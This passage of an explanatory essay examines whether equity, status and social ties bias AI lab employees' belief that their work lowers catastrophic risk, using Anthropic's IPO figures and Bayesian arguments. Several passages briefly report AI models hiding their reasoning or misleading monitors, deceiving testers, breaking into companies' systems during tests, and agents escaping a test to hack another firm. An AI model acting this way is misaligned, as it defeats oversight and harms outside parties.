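# Whether money and status undermine AI insiders' judgment that their work reduces risk

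## What insiders are judging and what they stand to gain

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Many of the people who build them believe that such systems could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. Many also believe that their own involvement reduces the danger. Critics answer that people with large shareholdings, high salaries and a central role in AI development are badly placed to judge whether their involvement helps, and some add that insiders should leave that judgment to people with nothing to gain. Defenders reply that insiders know the technology best. A third camp would let insiders keep making the judgment but change the incentives they face.

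In this debate, an insider is anyone who works for or leads a company that builds frontier models. An outsider judges such a company without working for it, but may still have a stake in the answer. A stake is whatever a person gains or loses depending on which answer people accept, including reputation and friendships as well as shares and salary.

The usual account of conflict of interest comes from the political theorist Dennis Thompson, who wrote about doctors and medical researchers in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1993. He defined a conflict as a set of conditions under which a secondary interest, such as money, tends to have undue influence on professional judgment about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare. Having a conflict doesn't imply wrongdoing, so a surgeon who owns shares in an implant maker has one even if she never picks the wrong implant. Thompson thought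 most secondary interests were legitimate, and that rules single out money because people can measure it, not because it corrupts more than ambition does. A conflict is more serious when the influence is more likely or would do more harm. The influence is more likely when the gain is larger, the tie is closer or the person has more discretion.

The definition requires a duty that money could interfere with, such as a doctor's duty to patients. Anthropic's own charter language provides one. Anthropic (2026) calls itself a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a declared public purpose, and gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. An employee who helps decide whether a model is safe to release therefore owes that judgment to more people than the shareholders.

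Money can distort such a decision in two ways. One is motivated reasoning, in which a person weighs evidence to favour the conclusion she wants, usually without noticing. She accepts a welcome argument after one reading but rereads an unwelcome one to look for a flaw. The other is acting against her own judgment. An executive may see that a pause is right and still vote against it because she would lose too much. The dispute over insiders' judgment is mostly about motivated reasoning, though a large enough stake makes both more likely.

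### The participation judgment

The belief at issue, that the risk of catastrophe is lower with one's work than without it, can go by the name of the participation judgment. Let R₁ be the probability of catastrophe with the company in the field, and R₀ the probability had it stayed out. The judgment is true of the company if R₁ is smaller than R₀. The gap has two pieces:

R₁ − R₀ = A − S

A is the risk the company adds, mainly by making dangerous systems arrive sooner and by giving rivals a reason to hurry. S is the risk it removes through safety research, better industry practice or support for regulation.

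The level of danger from AI affects the sign of this sum less than one might expect, because greater danger tends to increase both A and S. It does make the question more urgent, and Anthropic itself acknowledges the danger. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reported that the company's prospectus, the document it gives investors before selling them shares, warned of new bioweapons and of AI evolving beyond what humans can understand and control.

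Both A and S depend heavily on who would do the work otherwise. If other companies would have built equally capable models at nearly the same date, A is small. Likewise, if other researchers would have made the same safety discoveries, S is small. An insider who treats the company's capabilities work as replaceable but its safety work as unique needs a reason for the difference. Rivals might care less about safety, for example, but the insider would need evidence that they do. The insider also has to guess what the company's current staff would be doing instead. Some would be in universities or government, and others would be at competitors.

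Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk without the company is 20 percent, the company's effect on the race adds 3 points, and its safety work removes 5. The risk is then 18 percent, and the insider is right to stay in the field. If the race effect is really 6 points, the risk is 21 percent and the insider is wrong. Nobody can measure the race effect precisely enough to tell 3 points from 6, so a modest bias in reading ambiguous evidence is enough to reverse the insider's conclusion.

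"My company lowers risk" and "my being there lowers risk" are separate claims. A safety researcher may think her employer makes the world more dangerous and still reasonably believe that it would be worse without her. An engineer at a company that does lower risk may be adding to A while his colleagues add to S, or may be so easily replaced that his presence changes nothing. To a first approximation, an employee strengthens whatever the company is already doing, so someone who thinks the company is harmful needs a specific explanation of how her own work lowers risk. The first claim helps justify the value of the shares and the company's good name, while the second helps justify keeping the job, so an insider who stops believing the first can still use the second as a reason not to resign.

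### The size of the financial stake

AI companies pay much of their staff's compensation in equity. A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed when the company grants the option, called the exercise price. If the share price rises above it, the holder can gain the difference. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give the employee a share at no charge. Employees normally earn both in portions by staying at the company, which is called vesting, and forfeit the unvested part if they leave early.

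Anthropic's figures are the most detailed available. It sold shares to the public at $83 each and says trading on the Nasdaq began on 19 November 2026. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, the options that staff held at the end of 2023 let them buy shares for an average of 52 cents each. Options granted in 2024 had an average price of $1.30, so they were worth an average of $81.70 each at the offer price. Equity awards extended well beyond researchers. A 2024 posting for an administrative job managing calendars and expense claims, with a salary of $140,000 to $190,000, listed equity as a major part of the pay.

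The usual figure for the staff as a whole is $232 billion. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over…*, divided that estimate by 5,300 employees and got roughly $44 million each. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, cites the filing for about 1.8 billion options at an average exercise price of $2.91, plus more than 1.1 billion other awards. At $83 a share, the options are worth about $144 billion after the exercise price and the other awards about $91 billion. The total of $235 billion is close enough to suggest that the $232 billion is the paper value of all outstanding awards.

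If so, the total would include awards that have not vested. The Business Times reports that about $73 billion of the $119 billion gain on options had vested at 30 September. The total would leave out shares that employees already owned from exercising options. It is also unclear whether the total counts former staff. Some of them held stock, since a sale that Anthropic arranged in April 2026 included both current and former employees, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. If the $232 billion includes any of their awards, $44 million overstates the average for people who still work at Anthropic.

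The filing does not show how the awards divide among individuals, so every figure for the spread is a modelled estimate. The most quoted figures come from Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares. Mint reports them as about 5,100 employees above $1 million, some 2,800 above $10 million and nearly 600 above $100 million. On those numbers the median employee holds more than $10 million, and the early hires pull the mean far above most people's holdings. The models are shaky, though. Only weeks earlier, Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* carried an estimate, also credited to Hill, of around 50 employees above $100 million. Sacra, a research firm, used a different measure and estimated that about 2,800 current and former employees had at least $1 million in vested equity before tax. Reuters could not verify either firm's work. It seems safe to believe that most staff hold life-changing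 sums, but the number with $100 million does not deserve much weight.

The founders' holdings need no model. The prospectus lists them, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reproduces the table: each of the seven had roughly 240 million shares, sold 3,378,378 in the offering and kept between 237 and 241 million. At $83 each founder took out about $280 million before fees and tax and retained between $19.7 billion and $20 billion. (All seven have pledged to give away 80 percent of their holdings, and together they keep majority voting control.)

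Press reports of Anthropic's total value on its first day range from $1.27 trillion to more than $2 trillion, partly because the share price moved and partly because writers count shares differently. The Free Press Journal's *Here's How Much Anthropic's Seven Co-Founders Could Each Be Worth* derives about 16.9 billion shares at 30 June on a fully diluted basis, which counts every option and award as a share. Other market values imply a count closer to 13 billion. Dated share prices are a better guide to what insiders gained and lost. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports that the stock touched $115.10 on the first day, fell to $73.85 on 25 November and reached a record $122.18 on 3 December.

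Little of this wealth was cash. Non-founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first day and may sell another 35 percent after the company publishes its fiscal 2026 results early in 2027. After that, Mint reports, most staff must use a 10b5-1 plan, a written schedule that sets the number of shares, price and date of sales in advance. Anthropic requires many of them to wait 60 days between making the plan and the first sale. The founders cannot sell most of their stock for 365 days, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. These rules guard against insider trading, but they also keep employees' wealth tied to the share price. Someone who comes to believe in January that the company should stop training its next model cannot sell all their shares before arguing for it.

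Comparable figures for other companies are older and less complete. The closest for OpenAI is a $6.6 billion share sale in October 2025, at a valuation of about $500 billion. *AI div spreman za izlazak na burzu?*, from tportal, mentions the sale but doesn't say who sold or how much staff hold in total. In August 2025, TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* described reported Microsoft offers of more than $400,000 in salary and nearly $2 million in stock on joining, and rival packages in the hundreds of millions for a few researchers. SpaceX, the parent of xAI, reportedly made millionaires of about 4,400 of its 22,000 staff when it listed in June 2026, but many of them work on rockets rather than AI. An engineer at Google or Meta may also hold a great deal of stock, but its price depends largely on advertising, so a pause in frontier development would probably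 affect it less than it would affect Anthropic's.

### What a pause would cost one employee

An employee with $40 million of Anthropic stock at the offer price holds about 482,000 shares. If a pause in development cut the price by 30 percent, from $83 to $58.10, she would lose $12 million before tax, or 63 years of the top salary in that administrative posting. If she had sold her 10 percent on the first day, she would lose $10.8 million. If she had also sold the 35 percent at the same price, she would have $22 million left in the stock and would lose $6.6 million. A founder would lose about $6 billion in the same pause.

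Options with a very low exercise price behave much like shares. If the share price fell 30 percent, from $83 to $58.10, the gain on an option with an exercise price of $2.91 would shrink by 31 percent. A hypothetical late hire with an exercise price of $50 would see the gain drop from $33 a share to $8.10, a loss of about three quarters. So the newest employees can have less money in the company and still lose a larger proportion of it when the share price falls.

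The 30 percent drop is an assumption, and it could be too low for a company that stops alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets the filing to mean that the business depends on AI that helps build better AI, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. An industry-wide pause might cause a smaller drop because it would also hold those rivals back. A drop of about 30 percent is plausible, since the stock fell 36 percent from its first-day high to its low six days later without any pause, then recovered.

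An employee would lose $12 million if a pause happened, but her expected loss from speaking up depends on how much she raises the chance of one. If she raises it by one percentage point, she loses $120,000 in expectation. For most staff the figure is probably smaller, because few can shift such a decision by a whole point. A chief executive whose word could settle the decision would expect to lose close to the full $6 billion. The financial incentive is therefore strongest for the people with the most discretion, which is where Thompson would expect a conflict of interest to do the most harm. However, an employee left with $28 million is still rich, and the last $12 million may influence her much less than the first $12 million did.

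### Standing, secrets and a place in history

Some of what insiders would lose is social. Frontier AI is a small field whose members work together, share houses and marry one another. An employee who concludes that her company raises the risk of catastrophe is also concluding that her friends are adding to that risk. If she says so, her relationships suffer within days, regardless of the company's share price.

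Insiders also gain access. They see models before the public does and hear plans that competitors would pay for. In a 1944 lecture called "The Inner Ring", C. S. Lewis described the wish to be among the people who know as one of the strongest and least noticed motives in working life. Leaving a laboratory ends that access at once. Under Anthropic's selling rules, employees give up some freedom to sell and may learn more secrets in return. Mint reports that a wealth adviser to Anthropic employees told Business Insider that fixed selling plans could make it easier for executives to discuss sensitive matters with staff.

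The largest of these stakes may be the sense of doing something historic. If the participation judgment is true, insiders are helping to steer humanity through its most dangerous invention. Discovering that it is false would mean learning that they are helping to bring the danger on. That is much worse than learning that one's work was pointless, which people in most jobs can get over with some embarrassment, so insiders have a stronger reason to avoid finding out.

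Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that several of his staff had turned down Meta's offers, and that Meta was trying to buy something that money cannot buy, "alignment with the mission". TechRepublic's report of his remark also cited SignalFire research, which found that Anthropic had kept 80 percent of its early hires for two years, against 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 at OpenAI and 64 at Meta. In IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*, Hill's chief executive, Andrew Benson, attributed Anthropic's low turnover to employees understanding what they could give up by leaving. Retention figures don't show which explanation is right, and the same person may stay for both reasons. DeepMind's rate is almost as high, though its staff hold shares in a parent company that a pause would hurt less, so equity tied to a single laboratory is unlikely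 to be the only reason people stay.

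## The case for distrusting insiders' judgment

Critics of the AI companies do not have to settle whether staff stay for the money or for the mission. Either one gives an employee a reason to want the participation judgment to be true, and the critics' argument starts there. No single writer sets out the whole of it, but the pieces fit together like this:

1. An insider who concluded that her work raises the risk of catastrophe would stand to lose money, friends and a flattering picture of her own life.
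2. People with that much to lose from a conclusion tend not to reach it when the evidence leaves them room.
3. The evidence about participation leaves a great deal of room, and no result ever comes in to correct a mistake.
4. Colleagues rarely correct it either, because they have the same stake, and people who disagree mostly stay away or leave.
5. So most insiders would believe that their work lowers the risk even if it raised it.
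6. Their believing it is therefore weak evidence that it is true.

Adam Scholl makes the financial part of the case in *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place. The staff whom AI companies pay substantially in equity, he writes, include the people who decide whether a new model is safe to build and release, so "roughly everyone within these companies charged with sounding the alarm" risks huge sums by sounding it. (His remedy, as the title suggests, is to pay them in cash.)

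Scholl's evaluators judge whether one model is safe, a narrower question than whether the company should exist, and a "no" from them can delay a launch. An engineer who concludes that her company does more harm than good loses something only if she does what she then feels bound to do, such as resign. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, quit Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, after four months there and two months before any of his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

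The columnist Parmy Olson is more concerned with the founders. In a piece that NDTV carried the week after Anthropic's flotation, she argues that even if all seven sincerely believe in building AI safely, their holdings give them a huge interest in the company's growth. Having seven founders is little protection if they think alike. Former employees told her that the house view on existential risk was difficult to contradict. This is weaker support than it looks, because the house view is that AI is very dangerous, and employees who can't call the danger exaggerated may still be able to say that the company is part of it. But Olson describes a creed that combines approaching doom with Anthropic's special role in averting it, and staff who can't question the danger may find it no easier to question the company's role.

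Her precedent is Facebook, which went public in 2012. She writes that its executives kept invoking the mission of connecting people while they changed the news feed in ways that boosted sensational posts and kept users scrolling. She thinks Anthropic could invoke the need to keep up with rivals in the same way, since that need can justify moving at any speed.

Some critics on LessWrong take this further. They think a frontier company will see itself as responsible whatever it does, because staff find a reason why each new step was the careful one, and anyone who can't find a reason leaves. They also think safety research gets funded as long as it doesn't delay the next model. They accept that many of the employees are sincere. But these critics can explain away almost any evidence against their view, dismissing safety work as trivial if it demands little of the company and as publicity if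 it demands a lot. Their view is then no more responsive to evidence than the belief they are criticising. They can avoid this problem only by saying in advance what would change their minds. Some do, saying they would be persuaded if a company made a large sacrifice for safety that didn't improve its reputation or products.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and longtime writer on AI risk, has argued that moral views are in large part a status game, and that people ignore this because talking about status lowers their own. If he is right, that would help explain why both sides talk so much about equity, which is less embarrassing to discuss. Dai turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first funding round, mainly to avoid endorsing its plans or adding to the danger, but also because owning shares might have biased him in the company's favour. Declining shares removes that source of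 bias, but anyone who gives up a fortune on principle then has a reason to want the principle to be right.

### Why nobody finds out

To check whether her participation reduces risk, an insider would have to compare the world with her company to the world without it, and she can only see the first. By contrast, a weather forecaster who biases her forecasts finds out within a day or two, and a surgeon who overrates an implant sees some of his patients return with problems.

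Even the final outcome would be weak evidence of whether the insider was right. In the earlier case, the risk with the company is 18 percent if she is right and 21 percent if she is wrong. The chance that everyone survives is therefore 82 percent if she is right and 79 percent if she is wrong. If everyone does survive, someone who started out undecided should be 50.9 percent confident that she was right. A catastrophe would be slightly stronger evidence, lowering an initially undecided survivor's confidence from 50 percent to 46.

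Until then, the evidence supports either answer. When a company finds that its own model deceives testers, its staff can take this as proof that safety research at the frontier is worthwhile, while critics can take it as proof that the company has built something deceptive. When a rival launches a better model a month after the company's own release, the company may have provoked the launch, or the rival may have already planned the date. Both readings are reasonable, so an insider who always picks the one that favors the company never makes a mistake that a colleague could point to.

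Insiders' judgment also depends on their opinion of rival companies, which they can't see inside any better than most people can. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. But he described "maybe excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which can help staff justify pushing ahead.

Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, claims that dozens of people there work on making models more capable because they think it does good to have Anthropic at the frontier, though they would refuse the same work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. If staff at OpenAI believe that powerful AI is safer with them than with Anthropic, at least one of the two groups is wrong. Nobody needs to know anything about AI to work that out. (It doesn't follow that either company raises the risk, since both might be better than whoever would replace them.)

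### Four channels

Motivated reasoning is most effective on a judgment with many parts, because a small bias in each part can be enough to change the conclusion. Suppose a company's effect on the race really adds 6 points of risk. An insider estimates this effect by multiplying three quantities: the number of months by which the company has brought dangerous systems forward, the share of those months that rivals would not have contributed anyway, and the risk each month adds. If she puts each one 20 percent too low, she gets 6 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 3.1 points. Her company's safety work removes 5 points, so she concludes that the company lowers risk by about 2 points when it actually raises risk by 1.

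An error of 20 percent in any of those quantities would be understandable, given how little anyone knows about them. The bias shows only when all three errors are seen to point the same way, which is hard for her to notice because each estimate looked sensible when she made it. Some insiders reply that they have never noticed money affecting what they recommend. That may be true, but they probably wouldn't notice if it did, so their reply is weak evidence. Experiments are needed to find out how large these errors get in practice.

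Selection can fill a company with people who believe it lowers the risk, even if nobody's judgment is biased. Suppose 1,000 qualified researchers each think honestly about a company, and 300 conclude that it lowers the risk while 700 conclude that it raises it. The company offers all of them jobs. The 300 accept, as do 70 of the doubters, who want the pay or hope to do some good from inside. Half of those 70 leave within a year. About 90 percent of the remaining 335 employees then believe the company lowers the risk, though 70 percent of the people it approached do not. If Samin is right about the dozens of people he describes, they had settled the question when they chose which company to join.

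Some researchers who doubted OpenAI's approach have left the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher there, told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI was increasingly marginalising people who focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Richard Ngo, who joined in 2021, also left. In a message to colleagues, quoted in Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*, he wrote that the previous twelve months had made it harder to trust that his work there would benefit the world in the long term. When doubters leave, the average confidence of the remaining staff rises even though nobody has changed their mind. People who resign in protest are also a selected group, so their number is no better a guide to whether the work reduces risk than the number who stay.

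Critics who urge worried people to stay away strengthen this effect. *Devil's Advocate*, another LessWrong post, grants that such advice may slow a field short of qualified people. But it warns of "adverse selection against conscientiousness", because the people who take the advice are the ones who would have been most careful. A company that loses them becomes more confident and probably less cautious, so outsiders have less reason to trust its confidence.

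The employees who stay spend their days together, read the same internal documents and hear the same stories about rivals. By the time one of them hears a criticism of the company, a colleague has usually supplied an answer to it. An evaluator paid only in cash would feel these pressures just as much as one with equity. At least one Anthropic employee has publicly ranked them, along with the comfort of a stable and prestigious job, far above the value of the shares. The pressures are probably weaker at a company that has grown very fast by hiring from the rest of the technology industry, because many employees there see their work as an ordinary job, have no firm opinion about extinction, and have never considered whether their work reduces the risk.

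An insider can also judge the risk correctly and still act in her own interest. Take the employee who would lose $12 million in a pause, and suppose the pause would lower everyone's chance of dying by one percentage point. American transport regulators value small reductions in the risk of death at roughly $13 million per life saved. At that rate, the reduction in her own risk is worth about $130,000 to her. Even if she values her life ten times as highly as the regulators assume, it is worth $1.3 million, which is still far less than she would lose. The pause would save about 80 million other lives in expectation. She could accept all of these numbers and still oppose the pause, perhaps just by keeping quiet.

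Gizmodo, summarising a WIRED investigation, reports allegations that OpenAI became more guarded about publishing research on the economic harm AI could do, such as replacing jobs, and that at least two employees quit over it. One of them, the data scientist Tom Cunningham, wrote in an internal message that the economic research team was more or less working as the company's advocacy arm. The dispute was about jobs rather than catastrophe, but if Cunningham was right, the distortion came from what OpenAI chose to publish and not from what its researchers believed. An anonymous survey might reach employees who are keeping quiet, but it would not correct for those who have deceived themselves.

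### What an insider's word is worth

How much should a listener's opinion move when an insider says that her company lowers the risk? Let H be the claim that it does. By Bayes' theorem, the listener should multiply the odds she gave H beforehand by the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(insider says yes, if H is true) ÷ P(insider says yes, if H is false)

Suppose insiders say yes 95 percent of the time when H is true and 70 percent of the time when it is false. The ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.36. A listener who started at 50 percent, or odds of 1 to 1, should move to odds of 1.36 to 1, or about 58 percent. Now suppose a judge with no stake in the answer says yes 80 percent of the time when H is true and 20 percent when it is false. Her ratio is 4, so her yes should move the same listener to 80 percent.

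| | Says yes if H is true | Says yes if H is false | 50% becomes, after a yes | 50% becomes, after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 95% | 70% | 58% | 14% |
| Disinterested judge | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |

When the company does lower the risk, the disinterested judge is wrong four times as often as the insider. Her yes is still much stronger evidence, because she would seldom say it if it were false. The last column helps explain why resignations attract so much attention. On these numbers, an insider's no is stronger evidence than a disinterested judge's, because insiders have so many reasons not to say it. That holds only if the insider has no other motive for saying no, and a former employee may have one. Coxon, for example, still holds equity in OpenAI, where he worked before.

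These percentages are invented, and the result is most sensitive to the 70. If insiders would say yes 90 percent of the time even when their company was raising the risk, hearing them say it raises the listener's estimate from 50 percent to only 51. If they would say it just 30 percent of the time, her estimate rises to 76. Much of the disagreement between critics and defenders of the insiders is about this number, which nobody has measured.

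If Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees judged independently, their answers would make it clear whether the company lowered or raised the risk. Even ten independent insiders who all said yes would have a combined likelihood ratio of 1.36 to the tenth power, or about 21, enough to raise a listener's confidence that the company lowered the risk from 50 percent to 95 percent. Among all 5,300, about 5,035 would say yes if the company lowered the risk and about 3,710 if it raised it.

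The count would not work, because the employees' mistakes have common causes. They responded to the same recruiting pitch and hold the same shares, so whatever leads one to say yes wrongly will probably lead the others to do the same. If they always agreed, 5,300 yeses would be no stronger evidence than one, and the listener's confidence would stop at 58 percent. Wittgenstein compared a similar mistake to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it said was true.

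Statisticians have a rough guide for the cases in between. If the errors of n people have an average correlation of ρ, their combined opinion is about as reliable as that of this many independent people:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors in employees' judgments have a correlation of 0.2, the judgments of Anthropic's 5,300 employees provide about as much evidence as those of five independent witnesses, and doubling the staff would barely change that.

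Selection alone can do much of this damage. Imagine that 700 of the 1,000 researchers in the earlier example would think well of the company if it lowered the risk, but only 300 would if it raised it. Before the job offers go out, the opinion of a researcher picked at random is useful evidence, because a yes is 2.3 times as likely in the good case as in the bad one. After the hiring and the first year's resignations, 98 percent of the employees say yes in the good case and 90 percent in the bad one. The ratio has dropped to 1.09, so an employee's yes raises a listener's confidence that the company lowers the risk from 50 percent to only 52, although nobody in the example has reasoned badly. The listener would learn more from the number of people who turned the company down, which is 270 in the good case and 630 in the bad one. In practice, though, people also turn down jobs for unrelated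 reasons, such as not wanting to move to San Francisco.

### A motive does not make a belief false

Insiders can fairly object to a careless version of this argument, which rejects their belief because of where it came from without looking at the evidence for it. Philosophers call this mistake the genetic fallacy. A drug may work even if the chemist who says so owns shares in the company that makes it. Likewise, mentioning an Anthropic researcher's shares does not answer her argument about the AI race. The same applies to arguments from critics, some of whom have built careers on opposing the companies.

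The careful version of the argument concerns how far to trust an insider when nobody can check her reasons. If she publishes her reasoning and data, readers can judge those directly, and her shares in the company matter much less. They still matter somewhat, because she decided which considerations to look into and when to stop looking. Someone who reads only her side may find every step sound and still miss what she left out. Parts of her case may also rest on things she can't publish, such as how close her company came to holding back a model, and readers have to take her word for those.

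An insider's yes is still some evidence that the answer is yes, even after a listener discounts it. With the numbers above, it raises the listener's confidence from 50 percent to 58, whereas ignoring it would leave her at 50. It should make her more confident that the company is harmful only if she thinks insiders are more likely to say yes when the true answer is no than when it is yes.

To get down to 20 percent, she needs evidence about the company's effect on the race and about its safety work. Bias could enter that evidence in one way, by leading executives to misjudge the danger and release models they should have held back, which would add to the risk. A critic who claims this has happened has to identify those decisions.

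## The case for trusting insiders because they know more

Insiders are well placed to know whether executives have released a model they should have held back, along with much else that outsiders learn late or never. Their defenders argue that this knowledge outweighs the bias, since a well-informed judge who owns shares in a company may be more accurate than a poorly informed one who owns none. In the participation judgment, this argument is stronger for S, the risk that the company removes, than for A, the risk that it adds by speeding up the race, because inside knowledge bears mostly on S.

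### What insiders can see

Insiders' most obvious advantage is access to models that the public hasn't used. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They told her that both had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they had put on sale. The most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave the people monitoring them a misleading version of it. Researchers had been reading that reasoning to catch misbehaviour, so anyone who has watched the method fail has a better estimate of S than someone who has only read about it. Insiders also know more about how close dangerous systems are, but greater danger tends to raise A and S together, so this tells them less about whether their company helps.

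Incidents also bear on S. A record of what went wrong, who caught it and how fast is good evidence about a company's safety work, and insiders hear of near misses that never reach the press. Outsiders usually have to wait for a disclosure. Computertrends' *Výzkumník opustil Anthropic i celý obor AI* mentions one example, Anthropic's admission that its models had broken into three companies' systems during tests. But insiders can also find out late. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test in the summer of 2026 and hacked another company, neither company knew at first, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

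S also depends on whether a company would hold back a model even when doing so would seriously hurt it, and knowing how its leaders argue in private helps in judging that. When he resigned, Coxon wrote in a thread carried by Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* that many executives and senior researchers speak soberly to the press but admit their fear in private. Computertrends reports that Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, said people in the field tend to be more worried the more senior they are. That pattern fits poorly with a simple theory of financial bias, which predicts that the people with the most shares will be the least worried.

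However, several employees who spoke to Mills thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. Both accounts could be true, since an executive can fear extinction and still not know what the latest tests found, but the two accounts suggest different values of S. Most of Anthropic's 5,300 employees do not hear its leaders argue and have to rely on colleagues' accounts, much as outsiders rely on journalists'.

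In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) writes that before he joined the company, he had heard that its staff were overconfident about how far it would put safety ahead of money. He found the claim hard to assess from outside and planned to see what he thought once he was there.

Safety staff also learn which of their proposals the company adopts. Outsiders can read a paper about a new monitoring method, but they can't easily tell whether the company uses it or has ever delayed a launch because of it. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a post by a researcher about to join a frontier company's safety team, warns that changing a company's priorities is probably far harder than recruits expect. Its example is the safety-focused staff, some very senior, who left OpenAI in spring 2024 after losing confidence that its leaders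 would prioritize safety enough. While working there, they had learned something about S that outsiders could only guess at.

### The race looks much the same from outside

A depends on what rivals do and on what they would have done if the company had never existed. Anyone can follow release dates, prices, funding rounds and staff moves between companies. An Anthropic engineer knows little more than a good journalist about OpenAI's next model, unless she used to work there or has friends who do. She may know whether Anthropic brought one of its own launches forward because of a competitor's, which is a clue to how competitors respond to Anthropic, but nobody at any company can observe what rivals would have done without Anthropic.

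The reaction to Coxon's resignation shows the limits of inside knowledge. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which is research on making AI systems do what people intend. He replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, then published what the blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, calls a plan to keep building. Paddo concludes that the disagreement was never about the facts.

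That is only half right. The three men agree about the danger, which they can all see in their jobs. But Coxon also writes in his thread that he is optimistic about rival companies coordinating, and that people at Anthropic race because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. Working at Anthropic doesn't settle the factual question of how rivals would behave if it slowed down. The people who spoke to Mills were similarly divided, though they were close to the same debates. Some thought researchers could fix the problem of controlling the models, while others wanted the companies to stop training new ones.

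### An employee's defence

Insiders could also defend their judgment by denying that money affects it. When a reader asked Carlsmith why he was comfortable accepting equity, another Anthropic employee replied under his post that they barely thought about their own. They had often argued inside the company for things that would cost it money, and weren't sure they had ever thought about the value of their shares while doing so. They said that pledging half their equity to charity had been an easy decision, and that someone really motivated by money would put more effort into reducing their taxes. They thought that social and professional surroundings distorted people's views far more, and that a decision such as living in Berkeley or San Francisco easily had ten times the effect.

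Another commenter objected that money can sway people without their noticing. (Psychologists call the tendency to miss one's own biases the bias blind spot.) The employee agreed that readers should take this possibility seriously. They thought they had good grounds for confidence in their own case, but did not think readers knew enough to share that confidence. They did not claim to be unbiased, and listed their friends, their job, the fear of hurting people's feelings and the pleasure of being in the know as sources of bias.

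People can have evidence about themselves that they can't show to others, but much of this employee's evidence is introspection, which is what the commenter doubted. The points about taxes and the pledge are better evidence because they concern behaviour. Still, a person might neglect tax planning because it takes effort and yet be prone to motivated reasoning, which takes none.

The employee also pointed out that colleagues were giving far larger sums to similar causes, so the employee's own shares hardly changed how much good depended on Anthropic's success. This is a fair reason to think giving up the shares would achieve little. But it also means that a generous employee has a motive to want the company to prosper, even if she keeps nothing for herself.

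If friends and status bias insiders more than equity does, critics who talk only about equity have understated the problem. One participant in the discussion accepted that colleagues' beliefs were probably the larger influence, and concluded that staff should refuse the equity and also have an explicit plan for dealing with the social pressure.

### Warnings that cost money

A stake in the company can make an insider more believable when she speaks against her own interest. Economists call this a costly signal, because someone without the conviction wouldn't accept the loss. One person in the same discussion suggested that a call for safety from AI staff might be more credible if it would cost the speaker money. Another thought this worked better inside the company, where an employee arguing for a delay could tell her colleagues that she'd lose money along with them. The public finds it hard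 to tell what serves a company's interest, and many people think that talk of extinction is good for business.

A listener's belief about how warnings affect the share price can therefore matter as much as the warning itself. Suppose she is 50 percent confident that the danger is serious, and thinks insiders would warn her 50 percent of the time if it were and 10 percent of the time if it weren't. A warning raises her confidence to 83 percent. If she instead thinks that warnings raise the share price, she might expect one 80 percent of the time if the danger were serious and 60 percent of the time if it weren't. The same warning would then raise her confidence to only 57 percent.

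Coxon seems to have expected this suspicion. He told Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," which suggests he thought some people would expect his warning to raise it. There is a little evidence that such warnings can hurt a company's valuation. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price in early trading on the day that Mills's article appeared, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. But nobody has shown that the article caused the fall, and since its sources were anonymous, readers couldn't tell which of them owned shares.

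Polls taken soon after Coxon resigned suggest that many Americans take the danger seriously without trusting the companies. In a Politico survey of 2,064 adults, reported in The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and 48 percent wanted a pause. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, reported in The Straits Times, 73 percent worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. Neither report compares people who had heard the insiders' warnings with people who hadn't, so the warnings may have changed few minds.

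Even if everyone believed an insider's warning about AI, that wouldn't settle whether the insider's own work reduces the risk. An insider who says that AI could kill everyone gives up little if she adds that her company is the best hope of preventing it. She would give up much more by saying that her own work adds to the danger, as Coxon came close to saying on the day he left.

### How much bias is worth accepting

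Suppose two judges each estimate how many percentage points a company adds to the risk of catastrophe, with a negative number if it lowers the risk. A judge's bias is how far her estimates miss on average in one direction. Their standard deviation measures how widely they scatter around that average, and its square is the variance. Statisticians combine the two kinds of error like this:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

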